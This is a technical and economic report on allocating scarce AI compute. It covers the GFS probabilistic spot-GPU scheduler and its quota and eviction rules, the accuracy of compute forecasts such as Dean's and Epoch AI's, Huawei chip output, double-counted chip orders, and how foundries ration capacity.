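Two weighted sums of all these inputs forecast the trend and the cycle, which together give the mean. A third weighted sum, *h*, gives the standard deviation through the formula log(1 + *eʰ*), which is always positive. The standard deviation can therefore change with the time and the tenant. A department whose demand is steady at night and erratic in the morning gets a narrow forecast range at 03:00 and a wide one at 10:00.

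Training adjusts the weights to make the observed demand as probable as possible under the predicted bell curves. A bell curve gets lower as it widens, but the preprint's formula seems to omit the term that accounts for this and penalizes needlessly wide forecasts. Without that term, the model could always improve its score by predicting a wider range, so the omission is probably a mistake in the written formula and not in the software.

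### From a forecast to a spot quota

Next, GFS takes a quantile of each tenant's bell curve as an upper bound on that tenant's demand. The operator sets the quantile by choosing a guarantee rate, such as 95%. GFS then subtracts the sum of these bounds from the cluster's capacity. The remainder is the inventory, the number of GPUs the operator can expect to lend without having to take them back.

The table applies this to an invented cluster of 1,000 GPUs with three tenants. The totals use unrounded figures.

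| Tenant | Mean demand | Standard deviation | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 300 | 30 | 349 | 370 |
| Y | 250 | 20 | 283 | 297 |
| Z | 200 | 40 | 266 | 293 |
| Total | 750 | | 898 | 959 |
| Left for spot users | 250 | | 102 | 41 |

A 95% guarantee leaves about 102 GPUs for spot users, and raising it to 99% cuts that to about 41. Tenant Z reduces the spot supply the most, even though it needs the fewest GPUs on average, because its demand is the hardest to predict. At 95%, GFS reserves 66 GPUs above Z's average demand, compared with only 33 above Y's.

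The inventory is C − min(C, D), where C is the capacity and D is the sum of the bounds. The preprint has "max" instead of "min", which cannot be right. With D at 898, "max" would give 1,000 − 1,000, or no spot capacity, and it would give a negative number whenever D exceeded C. According to the text beside the formula, the inventory is zero when demand exceeds capacity, which is the result "min" gives.

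Adding the tenants' separate bounds is cautious because it allows for unusually high demand from all of them at once. If their forecast errors are independent, one tenant's surplus will often cover another's shortfall. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add, so the combined standard deviation is √(30² + 20² + 40²), or about 54. The 95% bound for total demand is 750 + 1.645 × 54, or about 839, which leaves 161 GPUs for spot users instead of 102.

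| Method | 90% guarantee | 95% guarantee | 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds, as in GFS | 135 | 102 | 41 |
| Pooled, errors partly correlated (0.5) | 155 | 128 | 77 |
| Pooled, errors independent | 181 | 161 | 125 |

If the errors are independent, high-priority demand would exceed GFS's reserve of 898 GPUs only about 0.3% of the time, so the nominal 95% guarantee would be 99.7%. The gap grows with the number of tenants. With 81 equal and independent tenants, the margin above average demand would be nine times as large as a pooled forecast would require.

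Real tenants are unlikely to be fully independent. A shopping festival or a popular new model could push several of them above their forecasts together. A shared daily peak doesn't matter much, because the forecast already includes it. If forecast errors are perfectly correlated, separate bounds and a pooled forecast give the same quota. An operator could measure the correlation from past errors and set a quota between those for independent and perfectly correlated errors.

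GFS also has to guarantee spot capacity for a period, which Duan and colleagues set at one, two or four hours. It calculates a bound on each tenant's demand for every hour in the period and uses the highest. If X peaks in the first hour and Y in the third, GFS reserves enough for both peaks at once, which makes the reservation still more conservative. But 95% bounds for individual hours can give less than 95% confidence over the whole period. If the errors were independent from one hour to the next, demand would stay within the bounds for all of a four-hour period only about 81% of the time.

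### The guarantee rate is a policy choice

The operator has to choose whether the guarantee should be 90%, 95% or 99%, because the demand records don't determine it. In the example above, moving from 95% to 99% takes 61 GPUs away from spot users even though the forecast is the same. The operator would be accepting a longer queue in exchange for fewer evictions, but a spot user who saw the smaller quota might conclude that high-priority demand had risen.

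Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, show one way to choose such a rate from costs. They study electricity reserves for a data centre, but the reasoning also works for GPUs. Holding back one more GPU always costs the operator the spot income it would have earned, but it prevents a loss only if demand is high enough to need it. The operator should therefore add to the reserve until the spot income given up on one more GPU equals the loss from being one GPU short, multiplied by the chance of being short. The best guarantee rate is one minus the ratio of that spot income to the loss from being one GPU short.

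If an idle GPU costs $1 an hour and a missing one costs $10, the best guarantee rate is 90%. The best rate rises to 95% if a missing GPU costs $20, and to 99% if it costs $100. The rate also depends on whose losses the operator counts. An evicted spot user may lose hours of work, while the operator loses only the fee. An operator that counted only its own lost income would choose a lower guarantee rate and evict more jobs.

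Duan and colleagues used a rate of 90% in their experiments and say they based their settings on industry practice and theoretical considerations. They did not derive the rate from the costs of idle chips and evictions.

### Correcting the quota after mistakes

Before offering capacity, GFS multiplies the forecast inventory by a safety coefficient, which starts at 1 and changes with experience. It then caps the quota at the number of idle GPUs plus those that spot jobs already hold with a long enough guarantee. If the forecast shows 102 spare GPUs but only 60 are idle and such spot jobs hold another 30, the quota is 90.

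The coefficient depends on how many spot runs recently ended in eviction and on how long spot jobs have waited. The published rule compares the eviction rate with *p*, the guarantee rate, which appears to be another mistake. With *p* at 90%, GFS would lower the quota only if evictions exceeded 135% of runs, which is impossible. It would also keep raising the quota even if 40% of runs ended in eviction, as long as spot jobs had waited more than an hour. The rule makes sense if *p* here stands for the tolerated eviction rate, which is 10% when the guarantee rate is 90%. The table uses that reading, with *e* for the recent eviction rate.

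| Recent eviction rate | Longest spot wait | New coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15% | Any | Old one × (10% ÷ *e*) |
| Below 5% | Over an hour | Old one × (1.5 − *e* ÷ 10%) |
| Anything else | Any | No change |

In the three-tenant example, a 90% guarantee gives an inventory of 135 GPUs. If 20% of recent spot runs ended in eviction, the coefficient would halve and the quota would fall to 67. If only 2% did and jobs were waiting for more than an hour, the coefficient would rise to 1.3 and the quota to 175. An 80% guarantee would have given about the same quota without the correction, so the correction can in effect change the guarantee rate the operator chose.

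The rule may also overreact, because GFS updates the spot quota every five minutes but measures evictions over the past hour or more. Unless the software prevents it, one burst of evictions could reduce the coefficient several times before the burst passed out of that window. The source code Duan and colleagues published should show which version of the rule they ran.

### Choosing which jobs to evict

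The last part of GFS assigns jobs to servers. Where possible, it fills partly used servers first to keep whole servers free for large jobs. It groups spot jobs together where it can and favors servers with few recent evictions for them.

When no GPUs are free for a high-priority job, GFS chooses which spot jobs to evict. Many AI jobs save their progress at intervals, so an evicted job loses only the work done since its last save. Suppose a high-priority job needs eight GPUs. One server runs an eight-GPU spot job that saved ten minutes ago, so evicting it would waste 80 GPU-minutes. Another runs two four-GPU spot jobs that saved five minutes ago. Evicting both would waste only 40 GPU-minutes but disrupt two jobs instead of one. GFS scores each server by combining the number of evictions with the amount of wasted work, and picks the one with the lowest score.

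Spot jobs never evict other jobs, and high-priority jobs always keep their GPUs, so a mistaken forecast mostly hurts spot users. It affects high-priority customers only if their combined demand exceeds the cluster's capacity or if the free GPUs are in the wrong places.

### How well GFS works

Duan and colleagues compared OrgLinear with six other forecasting models. Its average absolute error was 24.3% lower than that of the next best model, and its average percentage error was 19.2% lower. They also report a 33.3% reduction in mean squared error, which is equivalent to the 18.3% reduction they report in its square root.

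The upper quantiles matter more for quotas. At the 95% quantile, OrgLinear's error was 0.026, 54% lower than the 0.057 for DeepAR, an LSTM-based model that also predicts ranges. The paper reports the reduction as 45.6%, but that is the share of DeepAR's error that remained. These errors measure how far the predicted bounds were from actual demand, not how often demand stayed below them, so they cannot confirm that a 95% guarantee held 95% of the time. OrgLinear also trained in under eight minutes, while DeepAR took about eight hours.

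The headline results for GFS, 33.0% fewer evictions and 44.1% shorter queues for spot jobs, come from simulations of a cluster with 2,296 A100 GPUs. The simulations replayed about 165,000 real jobs from April to June 2024. Duan and colleagues compared GFS with four other schedulers, using the original number of spot jobs, then twice and four times as many. For each measure, the table shows the best result among the other four schedulers.

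| Spot jobs | Evictions, best rival | Evictions, GFS | Average wait, best rival | Average wait, GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1.30% | 0.74% | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Twice as many | 1.78% | 1.21% | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Four times as many | 1.63% | 1.24% | 67 minutes | 48 minutes |

The headline figures average the improvement over the three rows. (The paper reports a 44.1% reduction in waiting time, but its waiting times work out to about 45%.) The improvement in evictions is large in relative terms but amounts to only about half a percentage point, because Lyra, the best rival on this measure, already evicted few jobs. Lyra kept spot jobs waiting much longer than GFS did, however. Chronus, the rival with the shortest waits, doesn't allow evictions in the usual sense, and high-priority jobs took at least 11% longer under it than under the other schedulers. The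 main advantage of GFS in these simulations is that it did well on both evictions and waiting times.

The eviction rate of about 1% is also far below the 10% that a 90% guarantee allows. Adding bounds together is cautious, which probably explains some of the gap. Also, a small overrun in demand evicts only a few spot jobs, so the chance that at least one job is evicted is higher than the share of jobs evicted.

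In another simulation, Duan and colleagues tested the value of the forecast by replacing OrgLinear with an older rule used at Alibaba, which assumed that each tenant would need as many GPUs as at its peak in the previous week. The average wait for spot jobs rose from 10 minutes to almost three hours, and evictions rose from 1.2% to 8.1%. The longer waits are to be expected, since the older rule reserves enough GPUs for the peak all week. The rise in evictions is more surprising, but long queues may have led the correction rule to raise the quota too far. When they kept the forecast but switched off the correction, waits rose only to 36 minutes and evictions to 1.7%.

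With twice the original number of spot jobs, guaranteeing capacity for two hours instead of one made little difference, but a four-hour guarantee raised the average wait to 52 minutes, because few GPUs are certain to stay free for four hours.

The evidence from real use is less clear. Duan and colleagues compare a production cluster in January 2024, before it used GFS, with the same cluster in October 2024, after the switch. They report that evictions fell below 10% for every GPU model and that the allocation rate rose by up to 22.8%, with the largest gain on the A800. They value the improvement at $459,715 a month, or about $44 for each of the cluster's 10,365 GPUs.

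But the paper also uses October 2024 to illustrate the problems GFS was supposed to solve, including an eviction rate of about half and an allocation rate of 85% for the A10. In the later comparison, the eviction rate for the same month is under 10% and the allocation rate is 98.7%. Both sets of figures refer to the same table of GPUs, so one of the dates may be wrong, or the measurements may cover different machines. Even if the dates are right, demand and the mix of jobs could have changed over nine months, and the comparison has no similar cluster without GFS to control for such changes. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what the forecast adds, although they cover a smaller cluster and only one GPU model.

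### When the predicted range is too narrow

An upper bound is useful only if demand stays below it about as often as the forecast claims, a property forecasters call calibration. Yao and colleagues tested calibration on power records from the same 448-GPU cluster at MIT that Mughees and colleagues used. They trained several models on data from March to June 2021 and tested them on data from August and September. Midway through the training period, the average number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to about 350.

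One model, LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, predicted ranges meant to contain the actual power draw 90% of the time. For forecasts up to a day ahead, they contained it only 63.4% of the time. Most of the model's training data came from before the rise in use, and the spread it learned was apparently too small for the busier cluster. A neural network that used the previous 24 hours of data predicted ranges twice as wide, which contained the actual power draw 87.6% of the time.

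The top of such a 90% range is the 95% quantile, which GFS would use for a 95% guarantee. If the true spread of a tenant's demand were twice the predicted spread, demand would exceed that bound about 21% of the time instead of 5%. In the three-tenant example, X would need more than 349 GPUs in about one hour in five.

To correct the forecast ranges, Yao and colleagues shifted each quantile according to how far actual values had been from it in periods of similar activity over the previous two weeks. This raised LightGBM's coverage from 63.4% to 87.3%. The same correction widened the neural network's day-ahead ranges with almost no gain in coverage, so the correction is most useful for a model that adapts slowly. GFS instead uses feedback from evictions and queues, which affect users more directly than forecast errors do. However, an operator cannot tell from a rise in evictions alone whether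 the forecast was wrong or the scheduler placed jobs badly.

Yao and colleagues also found that forecast errors in successive hours tend to have the same sign. When they simulated a day's power draw without this correlation, demand fluctuated unrealistically and the calculated reserve was too large. Preserving the correlation reduced the reserve for the day-ahead forecast from 9.43 to 7.59 kilowatts and cut costs by 10.6%. An operator that guarantees GPUs for several hours faces the same problem because it must predict peak demand over the whole period as well as demand in each hour.

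### Lending idle chips without a forecast

An operator can also lend out reserved GPUs while they are idle and take them back when their owner needs them. Runway, which makes AI video models, does this on its research clusters. Runway's *No Idle GPUs* gives the example of a team that has reserved 80 servers but is using only 50. Leaving the other 30 idle can waste tens of thousands of dollars a day. Runway lends idle servers to a shared pool while guaranteeing each team its reservation. It uses Kueue, an open-source program that decides when jobs may start.

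This kind of lending can work without a demand forecast because it responds to teams' current usage. In the three-tenant example, 250 GPUs are idle in an average hour. A lending system could offer all of them, while GFS at a 95% guarantee would offer 102 and hold back 148. Lending uses more of the hardware but gives borrowers no assurance that they will keep the GPUs for an hour, so it suits short jobs and jobs that save their progress often.

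Alibaba has since described a system that asks users to say when they don't need their GPUs. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied six months of records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs and 81 departments. Under its SpotGPU system, a high-priority user can mark a job as "Standby" for a chosen period and receive a rebate. The job stays loaded but inactive while a spot job uses its GPUs. When the owner wants them back, the spot job has up to 60 seconds to shut down, which takes 13 seconds on average.

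Users released as much as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight, and spot jobs used about 90% of the released time. The rebate gives users a reason to reveal their plans, such as when they know a service will be quiet until 08:00. This is better information than a forecast based on past usage.

High-priority jobs alone held 68% of the GPUs in this cluster, and high-priority and spot jobs together held 93%. Li and colleagues credit SpotGPU with the difference, but a simpler system would also have run some spot jobs, so these figures do not show how much the design added. The scheduler was the only part they compared with a simpler version, which chose random jobs to evict and ignored past evictions when placing new jobs. Spot jobs finished 24% sooner with the full scheduler. This result is not entirely independent support for GFS, because the two schedulers use very similar rules and several people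 worked on both papers.

### Demand that the records don't show

All these forecasting models learn from tenants' past usage, but a tenant under a quota may have wanted more than it used. In the cluster that Li and colleagues studied, tenants cannot request more than their quota, so the request records don't show the excess demand either.

Suppose a tenant with a quota of 300 GPUs wants 260, 290, 320, 350 and 380 in five successive periods. The records show 260, 290, 300, 300 and 300.

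| | What the tenant wanted | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 320 | 290 |
| Standard deviation | 42 | 15 |
| 95% bound | 390 | 315 |

Records of use under a quota omit part of average demand and most of its variation, so a forecast based on them is too low and understates the uncertainty. Better accuracy metrics will not reveal the problem if the operator tests the forecast against later records under the same quota. The model could predict recorded use almost perfectly and still fall 75 GPUs short of a true 95% bound. If the operator then used the forecast to set next year's quota, the shortage would continue.

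Past use can also overstate what tenants need. Li and colleagues found that users reserve extra GPUs for daily peaks, equipment failures and special events. Jobs that serve live users kept a median of 6% of their GPUs' processing units busy. One department may therefore be short of GPUs while another holds many that are mostly idle, and a record of assigned chips can show both using their full quotas.

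Factors other than quotas may hide demand for a particular type of chip. More than 99% of jobs in this cluster specified a GPU model, so the operator has to forecast demand for each one separately. Users at first avoided a non-Nvidia chip that the paper calls XPU-A because its performance with generative AI was disappointing. After Alibaba improved the software, high-priority demand for the chip rose 2.5-fold. A forecasting model trained only on earlier use would have had no basis for predicting that increase.

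Operators can recover some of the missing information by letting tenants request more than their quotas and recording the requests that are refused. Statistical methods for censored data, in which values above a limit appear only as the limit, can then estimate the rest. But the recorded requests are reliable only if tenants have no reason to inflate them, and some rules for dividing GPUs give them one. A more direct test would be to raise one tenant's quota for a few weeks. If its use stayed at 300 GPUs, the old quota was probably not limiting it. If its use rose, the operator would still have to check whether the extra GPUs were doing useful work, since a tenant may use them just because they are available.

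## How accurate have compute forecasts been?

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of that year. Epoch AI's most recent figures imply about 21 million, so his forecast was roughly 14% too low. Forecasts for individual companies have been less accurate, some too high and others too low. These comparisons mostly test one estimate against another, because nobody has counted the chips.

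### Forecasts against later estimates

The April 2025 forecasts in the table below are all Dean's. Each company's holdings at the end of 2025 are his estimate for the end of 2024 plus his forecast gain for the year. The OpenAI figure is his 2024 estimate increased at 3.4-fold a year, his growth rate for the leading developer.

| Date made | Quantity | Forecast | Latest estimate | Do the definitions match? |
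|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100s Nvidia would sell in 2023 and 2024 | 2–2.5 million | About 2.7 million by mid-2024 | Partly: the estimate treats all Nvidia AI chips as H100s |
| April 2025 | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 21 million | Nearly: the estimate omits chips sold before 2022 |
| April 2025 | Production in 2025 | 11 million H100e | About 14 million | Nearly: the estimate counts sales |
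| April 2025 | Power needed, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Over 10 gigawatts | No: the estimate covers only 15 million H100e |
| April 2025 | Google's chips, end of 2025 | 4.0 million H100e | About 5 million | Nearly |
| April 2025 | Microsoft's chips, end of 2025 | 3.5 million H100e | About 2.8 million | Partly: the estimate covers only Nvidia chips |
| April 2025 | Meta's chips, end of 2025 | 2.7 million H100e | About 2.3 million | Nearly |
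| April 2025 | xAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.5 million H100e | About 0.55 million | Nearly |
| April 2025 | Compute OpenAI uses, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million | Nearly |
| Early 2025 | Capital spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta in 2025 | $320 billion (their own budgets) | About $410 billion | Nearly |
| August 2026 | Nvidia's revenue, quarter to October 2026 | $108 billion, plus or minus 2% (its own forecast) | $115.8 billion | Yes |

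Only the last two rows have outcomes that come from company accounts.

Dean's forecast of the total looks more accurate than the estimates behind it because his starting point was too high and his growth too low, and the two errors partly cancelled out. He put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's table gives 6.9 million. He expected the stock to gain 9.5 million in 2025, while Epoch AI's figures imply a gain of roughly 14 million. If he had applied his growth rate to Epoch AI's starting figure, he would have forecast a total of 14.6 million at the end of 2025, about 30% too low.

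The power forecast is harder to judge because analysts don't agree on which equipment and buildings to include. The Decoder reports Epoch AI's estimate that 15 million H100e needed over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 21 million would need about 14 gigawatts, close to Dean's 15. But the Europe 2031 scenario starts from about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026, twice his figure.

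### Why the outcomes are also estimates

Epoch AI's totals rose from about 15 million H100e in early January 2026 to 18 million later that month and 21 million in May, partly because the early totals were incomplete. Dean's forecast was 20% too high compared with the first total, exactly right compared with the second, and 14% too low compared with the third.

Forecasts and outcomes also share much of their data. Both Dean and Epoch AI rely on Nvidia's revenue and on estimates of what customers paid per chip. If both assumed a price 10% too high, both would count too few chips, and comparing their results would not reveal the mistake. Dean also checked his company estimates for the start of 2024 against older ranges from Epoch AI, which were wide. For example, the ranges for Google and Amazon each ran from 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e. Dean's forecast and Epoch AI's study of chip ownership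 also share reviewers, since both thank Erich Grunewald and Konstantin Pilz for their help.

The 2023 forecast of H100 sales shows how a forecast can be used as evidence that it came true. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Nvidia had earned about $80 billion from AI chips between early 2023 and mid-2024. At $30,000 per chip, the middle of its price range, that is about 2.7 million H100s, which already exceeds the forecast for the full two years. At $40,000, it is only about 2 million. Epoch AI had no good public breakdown of sales by model, so it assumed that most of the chips were H100s and cited the 2023 forecast as support.

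Company statements provide a more independent check. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a figure for Blackwell shipments that was 18% higher than the estimate from Epoch AI's model. A chief executive has reasons to choose flattering definitions, but Huang's figure did not depend on an estimate of chip prices.

### Company shares and capital spending

Dean's largest error was for xAI. He forecast that it would own 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost three times Epoch AI's estimate. He based this forecast on xAI's announcement that it would spend around $30 billion on AI servers that year. By contrast, the four largest buyers announced budgets totaling $320 billion for 2025 but, according to figures published by Tom's Hardware, spent about $410 billion, 28% more.

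Despite the extra spending, Microsoft and Meta seem to have ended the year with fewer chips than Dean expected. He must have overestimated how much of their money would go to AI servers, or how much computing speed each dollar would buy. His error would have been larger if he had known their 2025 spending in advance but kept his other assumptions.

Dean also forecast $400 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide in 2025. The four companies spent $410 billion, but this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because their total includes warehouses, offices and ordinary servers and leaves out every other company's AI data centres.

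Ownership turned out to be less concentrated than Dean forecast. By his figures, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would own 76% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that those four and Oracle together owned 71%. Smaller cloud companies bought more than he expected.

Dean's forecasts were more accurate for the companies that use the compute. His growth rates imply that OpenAI had 1.6 million H100e and Anthropic had 1.1 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later median estimates are 1.74 million and 1.19 million, and both of Dean's figures are well within its 90% ranges. However, those ranges are wide, and the comparison covers only one year of a three-year forecast.

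### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Chinese chip output vary more than those for Nvidia, because Huawei publishes no comparable sales figures. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum for all of Huawei's AI chips.

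Bloomberg also reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 for the whole Ascend range. Each 910C contains two dies, so this would be enough for up to 800,000 910Cs. Counting each die as a chip would double the forecast. Both 2026 figures are production targets, which Huawei may have missed or exceeded.

Epoch AI's ownership data also suggest that Kessler's figure was too low. Chinese companies had roughly a million H100e at the end of 2025, of which official Nvidia sales account for about 400,000. Most of the other 600,000 presumably came from Huawei, over several years. A 910C is about 0.8 times as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would add only 160,000 H100e. Huawei would then have had to supply most of the rest before 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that it overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute only in the year before April 2026. Epoch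 AI attributes that change to a pause in Nvidia's official exports, so the change does not show that Huawei's production had surged. Epoch AI also warns that the rated speeds may not reflect real performance.

Three unknowns explain much of the disagreement about Huawei. The first is yield, the share of dies that work. If a foundry processes enough wafers for 800,000 dies in a year, Huawei can make 120,000 two-die chips at a 30% yield, or 200,000 at 50%.

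Huawei can also ship chips made from stockpiled dies. It obtained many dies from TSMC through intermediaries before the United States moved to close that route. If it had 600,000 good dies in storage, it could make another 300,000 chips without processing any new wafers. An estimate of Huawei's shipments would therefore include chips that an estimate of Chinese factories' capacity would miss.

Memory may then limit the total. If each chip needs eight stacks of HBM and Huawei can obtain only two million stacks, it can finish at most 250,000 chips, however many dies it has. In this invented case, one analyst could report 120,000 chips by counting only new wafers at the lower yield, and another could report 500,000 by counting all the dies at the higher yield, while Huawei shipped 250,000. Stockpiles also make it risky to use one year's shipments to predict the next year's, because Huawei can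 use a stored die or memory stack only once.

The accuracy of Dean's forecast for China also depends on which companies and chips are counted. He expected China's four largest technology companies to own 8–9% of the world's AI compute between 2024 and 2027. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, or 7–13% including smuggled chips.

### Why orders are a poor measure of demand

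Forecasters often use chipmakers' order books as evidence of future demand. But in a shortage, buyers who expect to receive less than they order may inflate their orders, or place the same order with several suppliers and keep whichever arrives first. Some orders, such as Nvidia's unfilled Chinese orders, depend on a government's permission.

Suppliers can also overestimate demand even when no buyer exaggerates. Suppose an AI developer needs 100,000 accelerators, and three chipmakers each expect to sell it 70,000. Together they order enough memory for 210,000. If the memory maker can supply only half, the chipmakers build 105,000 accelerators, slightly more than the developer needs. The memory maker still has unfilled orders for another 105,000, which looks like a severe shortage. If it builds a new factory to fill them, about half of its total output will have no buyer.

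Firm contracts are better evidence than orders that buyers can cancel, but they don't solve this problem. Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* that the memory maker Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, has sold nearly all its 2027 output and is taking orders for 2028. If some of the two companies' customers are chipmakers relying on the same AI developer, even binding contracts may rest on demand that another supplier has also counted.

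Some suppliers also help pay for the demand they forecast. Nvidia expects roughly a quarter of its business next year to come from AI developers that it supports with its own balance sheet, according to Duprey. The Daily Star's *OpenAI takes its cut for expanding the AI boom* describes a deal in which OpenAI ordered 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over five years and received an option to buy part of AMD almost for free. These orders may well lead to deliveries, but they partly reflect the terms the suppliers offered, and OpenAI might have ordered fewer AMD chips without the option.

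### Altman's warning in November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this double counting at Semafor's Silicon Valley & the World conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. According to Duprey, he said many chipmakers were talking to their own suppliers while "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips". Infobae's *Sam Altman elogió a Jensen Huang, pero evitó pronunciarse sobre su regreso* (2026) says the journalist Reed Albergotti interviewed Altman at the conference but seems to place the remarks about chip supply in an interview with Fox News, so he may have made the point twice.

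*奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (格隆汇, 2026) gives a longer version of Altman's answer in Chinese. He said the industry had essentially one chip supplier for a long time, so anyone planning wafer capacity could estimate likely demand by asking companies like OpenAI how much they expected to need. Now, he said, several chipmakers each expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, but OpenAI could not buy every supplier's full output and did not need to.

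According to the Chinese report's headline, chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's demand, and its summary mentions double counting. Altman's quoted words are milder. His answer begins with "that's right", so he was probably agreeing with a suggestion from the interviewer. He also said that overall demand was solid, and Duprey understands his concern to be about whether supply and demand will match over shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia* reports that Altman said at the same event that revenues and demand were growing strongly.

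Altman knows OpenAI's plans better than any supplier does, but he also negotiates with those suppliers, and a customer can expect better terms if chipmakers believe it could buy elsewhere. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in the month before he spoke, but this does little to support his warning, because Huang had lost his job as chief executive the week before.

OpenAI's known orders make the warning plausible. Duprey puts OpenAI's commitment to Nvidia at about 12 gigawatts through 2030. The AMD order brings the total to about 18 gigawatts, more than nine times the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI also uses other suppliers, and still more chipmakers hope to win its business.

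### OpenAI's changing spending plan

OpenAI has struggled to predict its own compute spending. Its planned spending through 2030 rose during 2026 from about $600 billion to a reported $856 billion, an increase of 43%. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* cites an intermediate figure of about $750 billion from the *Wall Street Journal*.

By a rough calculation, the Nvidia and AMD orders could use most of the $856 billion. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud services in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is around $13 billion for each gigawatt used for a year. If OpenAI added the 18 gigawatts evenly from 2026 to 2030 and its cost per gigawatt stayed the same, it would spend about $700 billion on compute over those five years. That would have exceeded the original budget, and it would leave only about $150 billion of the $856 billion for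 anything else. If most of the chips arrived towards 2030, OpenAI would spend less before then.

Higher prices could account for some or all of the increase in OpenAI's budget. B300 rental prices rose 58% between late 2025 and late November 2026. If all of OpenAI's costs had risen that much, a budget 43% larger would buy about 10% less compute than before. OpenAI's long contracts probably protect it from much of that increase, so at least some of the extra money is likely to pay for more chips. A supplier that treated the whole 43% as new demand would still build too much.

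### Which way the errors run

Forecasts made about a year ahead have been roughly right for the world's total AI compute and for the amount the largest developers use. Suppliers and large buyers have mostly forecast too little growth, even for their own businesses. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was 7% above a forecast it had made only two months before the quarter ended. TSMC had to nearly double its original estimate of the equipment it would need.

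Forecasts for packaging and memory were also too low. The suppliers' own figures suggested that both would grow 1.6-fold a year. Analysts' estimates suggest that TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost 1.9-fold in 2025. According to Micron's figures, the HBM market grew 1.9-fold in value, though higher prices may account for some of that.

Dean assumed that packaging and memory would both double, which was closer. His production forecast was still too low, probably because he reduced their growth by a sixth to allow for harder manufacturing. Without that reduction, 1.9-fold growth in packaging and memory, multiplied by his expected efficiency gain of 1.35, gives 2.6-fold growth in chip production, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7-fold. The reduction lowers the result to 2.1-fold.

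The forecasts that were too high were mostly for single companies, such as xAI, whose plans depended on raising money and finding electricity quickly. Such forecasts can be far off even when the forecast for the world total is about right, because chips that one company fails to buy usually go to another.

All of these tests come from a boom, and forecasts made during a boom tend to look too low until it ends. If AI spending fell, a forecaster who had raised every estimate to correct for past underestimates could overshoot as badly as US telecommunications companies did in the late 1990s.

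Dean's next annual forecast is 40 million H100e at the end of 2026. If chip sales have kept to Epoch AI's recent trend, the stock will be about 56 million. His forecast would then be almost 30% too low, about twice his error for 2025.

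## How do chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers decide who gets scarce compute?

When chip supply falls short of demand, the companies in the supply chain mostly decide which customers go without. The first to decide are the foundries and memory makers, which sell much of their output years before they produce it.

### Reserving capacity at the factories

A chip designer that wants wafers in two years has to book them now. In a capacity reservation, a foundry or memory maker promises a monthly output and the customer promises to buy it. The customer may pay part of the price in advance, and some contracts require payment even for output the customer doesn't take. These terms move part of the risk of building a new factory from the supplier to the customer.

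At $20,000 a wafer, the price Epoch AI assumes for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, reserving 1,000 wafers a month for a year would cost a chip designer $240 million. A 25% prepayment would tie up $60 million. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about 75 minutes, but a start-up would have to raise it from investors long before it had a chip to sell.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a conference in March 2026 that Nvidia uses its capital to secure wafers, packaging, memory and even cables in advance, according to PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'*. If a company builds a memory plant and Nvidia promises to use it, he said, the company can "take that to the bank". In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that other chip designers would find it hard to make commitments on this scale.

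Most of the recent growth in Nvidia's purchase commitments came in a single quarter, when they rose by almost $250 billion, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. Tom's Hardware argues that this buying effectively denies rivals enough production capacity. The buying must make capacity harder for rivals to get, but it hasn't shut out Google, whose TPU shipments more than doubled in a year.

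The most advanced processes are the hardest for a newcomer to book. Unnamed industry sources in The Korea Herald's *AI demand chokes TSMC, gives Samsung opening* say that customers have booked all of TSMC's 2-nanometre output through 2028 and most of the capacity of a planned factory in Arizona. TSMC has not begun to build the factory, which should start mass production around 2030.

Samsung, the main alternative, introduced quotas in 2026. UDN's *韓媒：三星晶圓代工先進製程近滿載 新訂單改採配額制*, which relays a report in the South Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, says that Samsung's foundry division serves existing customers first on some processes and accepts new ones selectively. An executive at a chip-design firm said Samsung now concentrates on projects with clear prospects. Another industry source said a factory runs more efficiently when it makes a few products in large volumes. A quota based on efficiency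 therefore favours big customers, even if Samsung does not want to exclude small ones. Samsung may still consider a newcomer that is large enough, and aicentral reports that it has held early talks with Anthropic about a custom 2-nanometre chip.

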